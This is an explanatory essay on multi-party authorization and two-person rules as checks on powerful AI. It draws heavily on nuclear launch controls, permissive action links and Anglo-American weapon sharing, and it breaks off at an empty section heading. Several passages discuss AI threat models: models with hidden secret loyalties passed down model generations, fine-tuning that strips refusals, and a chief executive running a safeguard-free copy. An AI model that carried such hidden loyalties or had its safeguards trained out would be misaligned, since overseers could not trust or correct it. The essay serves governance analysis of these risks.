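# Multi-party authorization and the two-person rule for powerful AI systems

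## What is multi-party authorization, and why propose it for AI?

Multi-party authorization is a rule or mechanism that requires several parties to approve an action before it can happen. The smallest case is the two-person rule, under which no one may perform a critical act or have access to critical material without a second authorized person. The US Air Force applies this rule to the crews who launch nuclear missiles, and some banks give each of two employees half of the vault combination. IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024) describes a setting in Workspace, Google's suite of email and document tools, that requires an administrator to get a colleague's approval before making a sensitive change, such as switching off the extra login checks that back up a password.

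A second person adds little beyond a signature unless they can tell when something is wrong. In its glossary entry for *dual authorization*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that each of the two people must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure.

Researchers who worry about AI and political power want to extend multi-party authorization to powerful AI systems, so that no chief executive, general or head of state could direct these systems alone.

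### What it is not

Under multi-party authorization, for example, a mayor could not sell a public building unless the planning committee approved. If she only had to hear the committee's views first, and could then decide alone whether to sell, that would be consultation.

Separation of duties is closer to multi-party authorization and more easily confused with it. It splits a job into steps and assigns them to different people, whereas multi-party authorization has several people approve the same act. In the example from NIST's *SoD* entry, the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also prepare it. The two concepts overlap, and NIST itself counts the two-person rule as a "dynamic" form of separation of duties. The difference still matters when the danger lies in the act as a whole. One engineer can clean the data and another can rent the computers, each correctly, without either of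 them asking what the finished system is for. Multi-party authorization requires each keyholder, meaning a person or body whose approval counts toward the total, to judge the entire act.

Multi-party authorization differs from a general political veto in what happens when someone doesn't respond. Under multi-party authorization, an act can't go ahead until the required people approve it, whereas a bill becomes law if a US president neither signs nor returns it for ten days while Congress is sitting. Multi-party authorization also covers only a short list of named acts, while a veto can block almost anything a legislature passes.

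### Thresholds, independence and locks

When a group has more than two keyholders, its rule must specify how many have to approve an action. A k-of-n threshold requires approval from any k of the n keyholders. For example, a sports club has a 3-of-5 threshold if its bank requires signatures from any three of its five committee members to make a payment. The club can still pay its bills when two members are on holiday, and it takes three refusals (in general, n − k + 1) to block a payment.

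The number of keyholders needed to start or permit an action (the use threshold) can differ from the number needed to halt it (the stop threshold). For example, if a train leaves only when both the driver and guard agree, but any passenger can pull the emergency brake, the use threshold is two and the stop threshold is one. A low stop threshold makes sense where delay is dangerous. Under US government guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, organizations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. With a stop threshold of one, however, a single nervous or hostile keyholder can halt legitimate work.

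Requiring several keyholders to approve an action gives little protection unless they are independent, meaning that no single person can appoint, dismiss, coerce or deceive enough of them to reach the threshold. For example, a restaurant owner who requires both his own and his bookkeeper's signatures on every cheque has almost as much control as if he signed alone, provided he can fire the bookkeeper.

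Approval requirements differ in what happens when somebody ignores them. A paper rule exists only in law, contract or policy, so the action remains physically possible without approval. For example, if a shop's policy says two staff must count the till at closing, one cashier can still count it alone. A technical lock builds the requirement into hardware or cryptography, so the action fails without the approvals. A familiar example is a bank deposit box that opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's key. Software can come close to this. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes an automated control on the code and settings that enter the company's production systems. The control helps ensure that an employee acting alone cannot reach user data without authorization and a justification, though whoever administers it could presumably still change it.

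### What the locks would guard

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In a training run, a program produces the weights by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers, using thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that starts from finished weights and changes how the model behaves. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also remove those refusals.

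Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests. It used to take little computing power compared with training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made significant gains by letting systems use more computing power on intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Someone with a lot of hardware can therefore get more out of the same weights than someone with little.

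Approval from more than one person could be required for three actions: starting a training run, getting access to model weights, and using AI in armed force. Training runs produce new capabilities. Weights are computer files that a thief can copy without removing the originals, so a safeguard has to work before they are copied. Nobody can take back a wrong approval of armed force once the shooting has started.

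### The argument from refusal

The case for multi-party authorization starts from the fact that rulers need other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, says that even dictators maintain their power by relying on soldiers for force, civil servants to carry out decisions, and a broad workforce for wealth. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes two layers of this dependence. A head of state needs a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, who could turn on him, and company leaders need boards and senior executives in much the same way. Further down, ordinary people have had leverage because others needed their labour, custom, military service and cooperation with the government.

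Rulers depend on people who can refuse their orders. Soldiers may decline to fire on a crowd, and an official can leak the order. Even rare refusals can matter, because a plotter must guess beforehand who will go along. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

AI may come to do the work of these people without refusing. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Leaders of projects that size have had to convince many people that the work was at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with an AI workforce. A coup would not require AI to replace everyone. Forethought points out that a few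 battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Developers already train AI systems to refuse some requests, and Forethought expects pressure to make systems in government and the military follow the law as well as their leaders. But whoever controls the training can change what a system refuses. A general might be able to retrain a model over a weekend, which is too short a time to change his soldiers' consciences. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

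Required approvals would restore some chances for people to refuse. If an AI system will not run, or will not fire, until several people agree, those people can decline. This is a weaker check than the one it replaces, because it requires the consent of perhaps five or nine people instead of thousands, and only for the acts the rule covers. A ruler can also try to abolish an approval rule, which was never possible with the need for soldiers. Both Forethought and 80,000 Hours concede that people in authority might remove such safeguards.

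The argument also depends on a forecast that AI will concentrate power. 80,000 Hours gives reasons why it might not: commercial competition could give consumers ever more capable models, and the runaway progress that would give one developer a decisive lead might stall or never begin. Approvals would then take time and bring little benefit. But waiting to find out is a bad plan, because once leaders no longer need anyone's cooperation, nobody has the leverage to insist on approvals.

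### Three risk factors

Forethought breaks the danger into three risk factors, and shared approval suits some of them much better than others.

It is an open question whether multi-party authorization protects against singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one leader. It can help if the leader's orders need approval. Forethought suggests that commands to large groups of autonomous weapons should take effect only after several people approve them, with more approvers for larger changes of objective.

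An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. A chief executive could order one generation of models to build the same loyalty into the next, until it reached systems that the military had bought and tested in good faith. In 2025 Forethought judged that doing this to a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, but expected it to become easier as AI took over AI research. Approval by itself is a poor defence, because honest keyholders could all approve a model whose secret loyalty none of them can see. Forethought therefore emphasises audits of the model, its training data and the code behind it.

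Exclusive access means that a few people have capabilities in weapons design, hacking or strategy that no one else can match. Shared approval is best suited to this problem, but a careless version could make it worse. Developers have good safety reasons to restrict dangerous models. But Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use for themselves, citing reasons such as productivity or legal liability, while their employees lose access. An approval rule that applied to engineers but not to chief executives would increase the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

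### The chief executive's copy

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI firm wants to run a copy of its best model without safeguards over a long weekend. Developers call such a version "helpful-only" because it does more or less whatever the user asks. She tells colleagues it is for a contract negotiation, but she really wants a plan to bring down a regulator who is investigating the firm.

Suppose the firm's system needs one approval and she is entitled to give it, so she can approve her own request. A few years earlier, an engineer would have had to load the weights and might have asked questions, but an AI agent does that job now. By Friday evening the model is running without any other person knowing.

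Now suppose that the head of security and the head of research must both approve, but both report to the chief executive. She needs only one conversation with the two of them, and if the head of security refuses, she can appoint someone else. Google's guidance on secure systems describes this problem in far more ordinary settings, where an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing over their desk. It concludes that the system has little value unless the technology and the social dynamics allow someone to say no. The chief executive might not even need the conversation, because her own staff manage the approvers' workstations. The guidance adds that approvers often all use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise several.

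The second arrangement still helps, because two more people know, either of them might tell someone, and there is a record. Google's engineers also suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful approval to an investigations team afterwards. This would help more if the investigators did not work for her too.

In the last version, the approvals must come from three independent bodies: a committee of outside directors whom she cannot remove, a government agency, and an auditing institute with its own funding. She has to give each a reason, and each can ask its own experts whether a contract negotiation calls for a model without safeguards. The bodies turn her down because it does not.

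A hypothetical example shows how much of the gain comes from the keyholders' independence. Suppose each keyholder other than the chief executive has a one-in-five chance of giving in to an improper request and a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable when a proper one arrives. Because the same person is pressuring the two subordinates, either both give in or neither does.

| Who must approve | Improper request succeeds | Proper request stalls |
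|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | 100% | 0% |
| Two subordinates, both needed | 20% | 19% |
| Three independent bodies, any two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three independent bodies, all three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

A second subordinate adds delay but no protection; if the two decided independently, her chance would drop to 4%. The 2-of-3 rule is easier to abuse than an independent pair (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104), because she can seek two approvals from three bodies, but it rarely stalls. Requiring all three approvals nearly eliminates abuse but delays more than a quarter of legitimate requests. Nobody will know these probabilities for real keyholders, and some pressures, such as a war, would affect all three bodies at once.

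All of this assumes that she cannot bypass the three bodies. If her staff hold the weights in usable form, she can run the model without approval and deal with the legal consequences later. A technical lock would keep the weights unusable until the approvals arrived, but it would also have to cover fine-tuning. Forethought warns that technical staff constantly fine-tune models for research, and that doing so could produce a model that acts against its original rules. Otherwise, she could request the guarded version for routine research and have its safeguards trained out.

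## How do nuclear two-person rules and permissive action links work, and whom do they bind?

The United States guards its nuclear weapons with a two-person rule for launch crews and with permissive action links, which are locks that keep the weapons from working until someone enters the right code. The people who designed these protections wanted to stop rogue officers, thieves and unreliable allies, but did not try to stop the president.

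### From the president to the missile crew

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, known as the football, that holds a list of prepared attacks and secure communications equipment. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces what happens when a president decides to use it.

The president contacts a command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon, and gives a code from a plastic card nicknamed the biscuit. The code confirms that the caller is the president, so that an impostor can't order a launch. It can't fire anything, though people often call it "the nuclear code".

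The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove it is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. Sending it can take as little as a minute. The unlock codes arrive with the order, so a crew doesn't have them beforehand.

Each Minuteman launch crew has two officers, who control the missiles from an underground launch centre separate from the silos. When a message arrives, the officers open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock, so neither can reach the contents alone. The safe holds a sealed card, and both officers compare its codes with those in the message. This lets them detect a forged order, and requiring both to check guards against one officer misreading the codes or lying about them.

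The officers next enter the number of the plan, which gives the missiles their targets, and use the codes from the message to unlock them. At the launch time they turn their two keys at the same time. The keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both, so an officer who overpowers the other and takes the second key still can't launch.

Two officers in the same crew can't launch missiles on their own, even if they conspire. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and each crew casts one vote when it turns its keys. A launch needs two votes, so a rogue crew would need accomplices in another launch centre.

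This 2-of-5 threshold also makes refusal less effective. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four officers could stop the launch if they were in four different crews, because a crew can't vote without both its members.

Suppose each officer independently has a one-in-five chance of refusing an order. A crew then votes 64% of the time (0.8²), and at least two of the five crews vote about 94% of the time. Now suppose one officer in a thousand would willingly launch without an order. The chance that two crews made up entirely of such officers are on duty in the same squadron is about one in 100 billion. Real officers train together and influence one another, so neither figure is a forecast. But the arrangement clearly allows an ordered launch to proceed despite many refusals,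 while leaving officers almost no room to launch on their own.

The low threshold is useful because an enemy attack might destroy some of the launch centres. The military also keeps an aircraft that can launch Minuteman missiles if the centres on the ground are out of action. Once the crews have an order, they can launch the missiles in as little as two minutes, and nobody can recall them after that.

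### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded device in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The United States developed these devices largely because, by the early 1960s, it kept nuclear weapons in several European countries, including some on allied aircraft that stood ready to take off at short notice. Under US law only the president could authorize the weapons' use, but an allied pilot might have decided to use one without that authorization.

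According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy wondered whether these arrangements were legal. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists other worries of the time: Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other, American officials did not fully trust France, and the Soviet Union was extremely afraid of Germans with nuclear weapons.

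Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covered all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American troops. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo with four possible aims, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- stopping a single disturbed person from using a weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirement of US control
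- stopping American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle
- making weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter troops from acting without authority. He thought a stolen weapon could not be fully protected until engineers made weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. He estimated that the widest of his five options, which Kennedy chose, would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

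Some early locks were mechanical combination locks that covered the socket for a plug needed to arm the bomb. Others were electromechanical and opened when someone entered a preset number. The earliest coded versions used four digits, so a thief who tried one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours.

Longer codes and limits on wrong entries guard against a thief who patiently tries every code. Bellovin reports that recent PALs use six or twelve digits, and that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. If a weapon with a six-digit code allowed ten tries, for example, a thief guessing at random would have a one-in-100,000 chance of finding the code. Bypassing the PAL is also difficult. One weapons designer compared it to a tonsillectomy performed "from the wrong end". The critical parts lie behind a tamper-resistant skin, so the thief can't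 easily open the weapon and work on the wiring.

The details of modern PALs are secret. Bellovin, a computer security researcher, worked out a likely design from published safety research and declassified papers. He thinks a PAL probably interrupts the high-voltage supply to the detonators. He also infers that the lock does not contain the secret that opens it, so a thief who took one apart would not learn the code. For access control in general, he advises finding the one path that every use must take and blocking it, because a lock anywhere else can be bypassed.

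American officers initially opposed permissive action links. They resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted, and they feared that the locks would fail in wartime. The original name, "prohibited action link", probably didn't help. Bellovin says the generals accepted the locks when they saw that they could put locked weapons close to the front line without the Soviets being able to fire any they captured.

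Installation was slow, even though the National Security Council gave the work the highest national priority in 1963 (*Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*). In 1974 some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

### The eight zeros

According to Bruce Blair, the code meant to stop crews in the missile force from unlocking their missiles was useless as a safeguard until 1977, because every crew knew it. Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later a researcher at Princeton, raised the matter publicly in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). He said crews had to check that a panel in the launch centre read 00000000 before they unlocked their missiles.

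In a document prepared for Congress in 2014, the Air Force denied that a code of eight zeros had ever enabled or launched a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 manual, the code switches are set at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering any other number. The March 1978 manual has such a step, and Blair says it was the first since 1962 to mention unlock codes.

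Blair's strongest evidence is the official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force. The command wrote that it needed to eliminate the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. Crews therefore had the code with them before the change, so the lock would not have stopped two crews who decided to act together, even if Blair were wrong that the code was all zeros.

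Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, found the zeros unsurprising, given how much the Pentagon worried about locks that might prevent a launch. But he objected that Blair had confused two devices. A PAL is part of the weapon, whereas the zeros belonged to a "use control system", which regulates the missile that carries the weapon. Thieves who detach a warhead would take its PAL with them but leave the missile's lock behind.

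Bellovin also argued that PALs had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. He is probably right about the main motive, and Kennedy's order did not cover missiles in the United States. But his claim is too broad for the weapons in Europe, because Wiesner's list of aims included preventing unauthorized use by American forces.

Strategic Air Command made the 1977 change to save money by employing fewer crews. Fewer crews meant more frequent shifts, and to make up for that the command wanted to let one officer nap while the other stayed awake. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force tolerated it. To make the naps official, the command needed another way to restrain the officer who was awake, so it took the code out of the launch centre and arranged for it to arrive with the launch order.

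### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Almost any device that helps prevent accidental or unauthorized use also adds a way for the weapon to fail when the president does order its use.

| Device | Whom or what it stops | When it could block a proper launch |
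|---|---|---|
| Two keys, far apart | One officer acting alone | One of the officers is dead or refuses |
| Votes from two crews | A single rogue crew | Only one crew survives |
| Unlock code sent with the order | Crews acting without an order | Communications fail |
| Limit on wrong codes | A thief who guesses | A frightened soldier keeps mistyping |
| Disabling after tampering | A thief who opens the weapon | An accident sets it off |

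The US military tries to measure the "always" requirement. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes a requirement to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out. The tests include simulated Minuteman launches twice a year.

When the two goals conflicted during the Cold War, "always" tended to take priority. In a review of journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) agreed with him that the perceived need for usable weapons had overridden concern for their safety. A lock with its code left beside it, for example, satisfied a demand for locks without any risk of delaying a launch.

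Wiesner had offered the military a similar concession in 1962. He wrote that commanders at any level could hold the codes, and that in an emergency somebody could release them to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the old state of readiness. Releasing the codes would also remove most of the protection when tired and frightened people were most likely to need it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that US controls concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president gives an order, but that in a limited nuclear war the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after the first strike, because fighting requires flexibility that is incompatible with tight control.

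### Sole authority

All these checks establish only whether an order came from the president, not whether it is sensible or lawful. The president does not have to consult anyone and can order an attack even if every adviser in the room objects. Jacobson (2018) noted in *Q&A* that no member of the Cabinet can curb this authority.

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army chief of staff wrote that the next atomic bomb was not to be dropped on Japan without "express authority from the President". President Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb. That fear was reasonable, because the weapons had no locks and whoever held one could set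 it off. The National Security Council adopted the president's sole authority as policy in 1948.

The usual justification has since changed from preventing use to making it fast. If enemy missiles were on their way, a president would probably have less than ten minutes to decide. But the authority also covers a decision to use nuclear weapons first, when nobody has attacked and there may be plenty of time to talk.

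In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training to join a Minuteman crew. Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training. At a board of inquiry, it took the position that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The Air Force discharged him in 1975 for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

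The Air Force's answer was a harsh but accurate description of the system. NIST's test is whether a person can detect a wrong procedure, and missile crews pass it only in a narrow sense. They can spot a bad code or a colleague who skips a step, but they can't judge whether the order is justified, because they sit underground without knowing why the president gave it or whether an attack is under way. Military law obliges them to disobey unlawful orders, but it also lets them presume that an order from the proper source is lawful.

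Only a few senior officers would know enough to object. General Robert Kehler, who once headed the military's nuclear command, Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called with no crisis under way, the officers who took the call should ask for more information and would have to refuse an illegal order. He thought it implausible that they would simply comply, though he would not call it impossible. Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that a president would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process.

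This is an old safeguard, in which rulers depend on people who can refuse their orders. It probably counts for a lot in peacetime, but it is weaker in war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president who went mad one day and ordered a launch. He saw much less protection against an erratic president during a war, when a lawyer could more easily defend a nuclear strike as proportionate.

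### Commanders who could act alone

The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, but in the early Cold War presidents gave some commanders permission in advance to use them, a practice known as pre-delegation. Communications were unreliable and warning systems barely existed, so a commander under attack might not have reached the White House in time.

In 1956 President Eisenhower first allowed air defence forces to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved instructions under which certain commanders could respond to a major attack if they could not reach him or had no time to try. Bundy warned Kennedy in 1961 that if Soviet forces made a large move while the president was out of reach, a commander in the field could begin a thermonuclear war without asking anyone.

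Standing orders, code-named Furtherance, also covered what to do if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Until 1968 they called for an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. President Johnson changed them after all his advisers recommended it. Later administrations continued to withdraw the advance permissions, and the last formal one seems to have ended in 1992. Submarine crews who had lost contact with their superiors could physically launch their missiles until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing coded controls.

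Pre-delegation gave authority to more people, but it was the opposite of multi-party authorization because each commander could act alone (a 1-of-n threshold). Every additional commander was another person who might make a mistake. Suppose ten commanders each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to fire in a crisis. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of wrongly firing is about 9.6%. If two have to agree, it falls to about 0.4%.

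The government did not choose that remedy. It reduced the risk by returning the decision to one person, the president.

### A second approver

Two senior officials have tried to add a check on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried by Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to come to him or the secretary of state if the president ordered a launch. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers in the nuclear chain of command to call him if they received such an order. Neither instruction had any legal force against an order from the president. Knight-Boyle quotes the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman, who consider military disobedience an unreliable safeguard without clear legal backing.

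In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with leaving launch decisions to one person. Members of Congress have introduced bills to constrain the president's authority, but none had created a second approver by September 2025, when she wrote that the president still needed nobody's consent. None appears to have become law in 2026 either.

Opponents of requiring a second approver argue, with good reason, that when missiles are ten minutes away that person might be asleep, out of reach or dead, and that an enemy who knew two people had to agree could try to kill one of them first. The argument is much weaker for first use, since the president could usually wait an hour for an answer. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent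 cause.

A bill would also have to name a second approver whom the president could not replace. The defence secretary, an obvious candidate, would not qualify, because a president can dismiss secretaries who refuse until one agrees. The hardware would have to enforce the requirement as well. If the command centre could still send the unlock codes on the president's word alone, the officers on duty would have to enforce the second approval against their commander-in-chief.

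### How locks on subordinates centralize power

Before nuclear weapons had coded locks, a president relied on the self-restraint of every general who had them. Bellovin notes that colleagues of Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, described him as worrisomely unstable. The two-person rule and the locks took away such generals' power to start a war, which made everyone safer. But these devices only stop others from acting without the president, who can still order a nuclear strike without their agreement.

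The 1977 change to Minuteman shows how this happens. Previously, officers guarded against an unauthorized launch by watching one another. Afterwards, they also needed a code from above to launch, so the command could let one of them sleep. The change made unauthorized launches harder without adding any obstacle to ordered ones.

This combination appeals to a ruler who wants to concentrate power, because it stops rebellious generals from using the weapons against him and loyal ones from using them too early. If a few officers refuse his orders, the other crews can supply the votes needed to launch. A two-person rule among subordinates can therefore tighten the ruler's control, even though more people take part in every launch.

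Adding more watchers does not restrain a leader they all obey. When the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, the Soviets declined because they preferred to have people watch other people. Bellovin describes three-party control by the military, the KGB and a political officer, which would have made it difficult for a colonel to fire a missile on his own. All three answered to the Communist Party's leaders, who could still order a launch through them.

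Locks can disperse power if different people hold the codes. Some later combination locks used five numbers so that two people could each know part of the sequence and neither could open the lock alone. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the codes for his locks. The mechanism would also have allowed the government to give half of each code to someone outside the chain of command, who would then have had a veto over the president.

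## Have independent powers ever shared control of a weapon?

The United States based Thor nuclear missiles in Britain from 1958 to 1963. Launching one took two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American officer. This is the closest the United States has come to giving an outsider half of a launch code. Britain had earlier held a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, but only by written agreement, and it lost that veto in less than five years.

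### Two keys for the Thor

In February 1958 Britain agreed to take Thor missiles. Sixty eventually arrived, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) shows that domestic politics shaped the arrangement. The Labour opposition was attacking the government for its lack of control over American nuclear operations in Britain, and during negotiations the government asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

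Britain shared real control of the missiles with the United States. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated them, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. A launch order had to come through two separate chains of command, one from the Air Ministry in London and one from Strategic Air Command. The missile could not leave the ground until the British key started the launch sequence. If the American key had not armed the warhead, the missile would have landed without a nuclear explosion.

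As another barrier, the original plan kept the warheads in central storage until a crisis. But getting a Thor ready would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on where the warheads were, compared with 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 it was decided to fit them in advance. American custody now amounted to little more than a key. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, was warned that if one key counted as exclusive custody, Britain could claim it too.

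The American key was also easier to get around. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault in every Thor. Another launch officer recalled that looking for ways around the two keys was "a game we all played". The Thors never had permissive action links, and Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed the missiles by themselves. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch. The agreement gave the two governments equal rights, but Britain had the stronger veto because it had the crews and the missiles.

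The keys controlled only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, put 59 of the 60 Thors at 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. Britain had no veto over an American attack on Cuba that could have started a war in Europe. President Kennedy had promised to tell the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, before doing anything drastic, but Sir Harold Caccia, the top official at the Foreign Office, warned that this did not mean Kennedy would consult Britain.

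In July 1962 British ministers decided to retire the Thor missiles, which were expensive and would probably not have survived a Soviet first strike. Britain kept its veto until the last Thors left service in August 1963.

### NATO nuclear sharing

Under NATO nuclear sharing, the United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries, and the host countries provide aircraft and pilots. American personnel guard the bombs and control the codes for their permissive action links. Using a bomb with an ally's aircraft therefore requires both the United States and the ally to take part. NATO's stated procedure also requires approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of member governments, but no lock or code enforces this requirement.

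Britain had a similar arrangement in the 1950s for American bombs that RAF aircraft were to carry. According to *Project E*, a 1957 agreement gave American personnel custody of the bombs and sole responsibility for storing and maintaining them.

American leaders worried about shared weapons when an ally had too much of the equipment. In 1962 the United States had 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and at the height of the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy and his senior officials feared that someone might fire one without authorization.

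Under nuclear sharing, the host country's veto is much weaker than the American one. A host country that refused to take part would ground its own planes, but the United States would still have nearly all of its arsenal. It could carry out almost any nuclear strike with its own bombers, submarines and long-range missiles. The arrangement has lasted for decades, probably in part because an ally's refusal would limit the United States so little.

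### Britain's paper veto

In August 1943, President Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, committed the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent".

The United States built and kept the bombs, so it could have broken its promise to get Britain's consent, but it did ask. In April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the two countries' joint committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that Wilson gave Britain's agreement to the use of the bomb against Japan on 4 July. Hymans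 (2009) notes in *Britain and Hiroshima* that this consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

Historians disagree about why Britain agreed so readily. The official British historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought Britain was too weak to do anything but rubber-stamp the American decision and hoped to earn cooperation after the war. Others, including Martin Sherwin, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and supported its wartime use to keep Britain in the project.

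Hymans objects that both explanations treat Britain as if it had a single opinion. Churchill's three closest lieutenants on the bomb all had reservations about using it before trying more diplomacy. One of them, the ambassador Lord Halifax, went to the US secretary of war on his own initiative and raised the possibility of giving Japan 48 hours' warning. But Churchill kept the project so secret that most of his cabinet and military chiefs could not have formed a view. When an official asked him to inform more of them, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

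This evidence shows that a whole country's consent can come down to one person. Churchill decided for Britain, and he made sure that hardly anyone could advise him on the decision. A better-informed cabinet might still have consented, and the Americans might not have listened if it had refused.

The US Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). That November two senators discussed it with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*. Lovett explained that Britain had wanted the consent clause partly because it feared reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe. He intended to scrap the clause and have most of Britain's uranium shipped to North America. Senator Arthur Vandenberg said that if the talks failed to achieve these aims, he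 would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain.

Britain did have uranium to bargain with. It held about 3,200 tons, and the American bomb programme was running short. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, recalled that the British negotiators arrived with instructions from their cabinet not to ship any. Midway through the talks they went home to consult and came back ready to make a deal.

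The settlement of 7 January 1948 gave the United States all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years and cut the British stockpile to a small fraction of its size. In return, Britain got an exchange of information that, in Lovett's words, seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". The settlement also dropped the consent clause. Lovett was presenting the deal to Congress and had a reason to make it sound one-sided, but a later State Department memo supports him. In *Background information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson, the department's atomic energy adviser, wrote that the United States consistently obtained most of the available ore and shared less information than Britain wanted.

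The governments ended the veto with a settlement that they recorded in the minutes of a committee meeting. Lovett's lawyers told him that such an informal arrangement did not need the Senate's approval.

### Warheads kept apart

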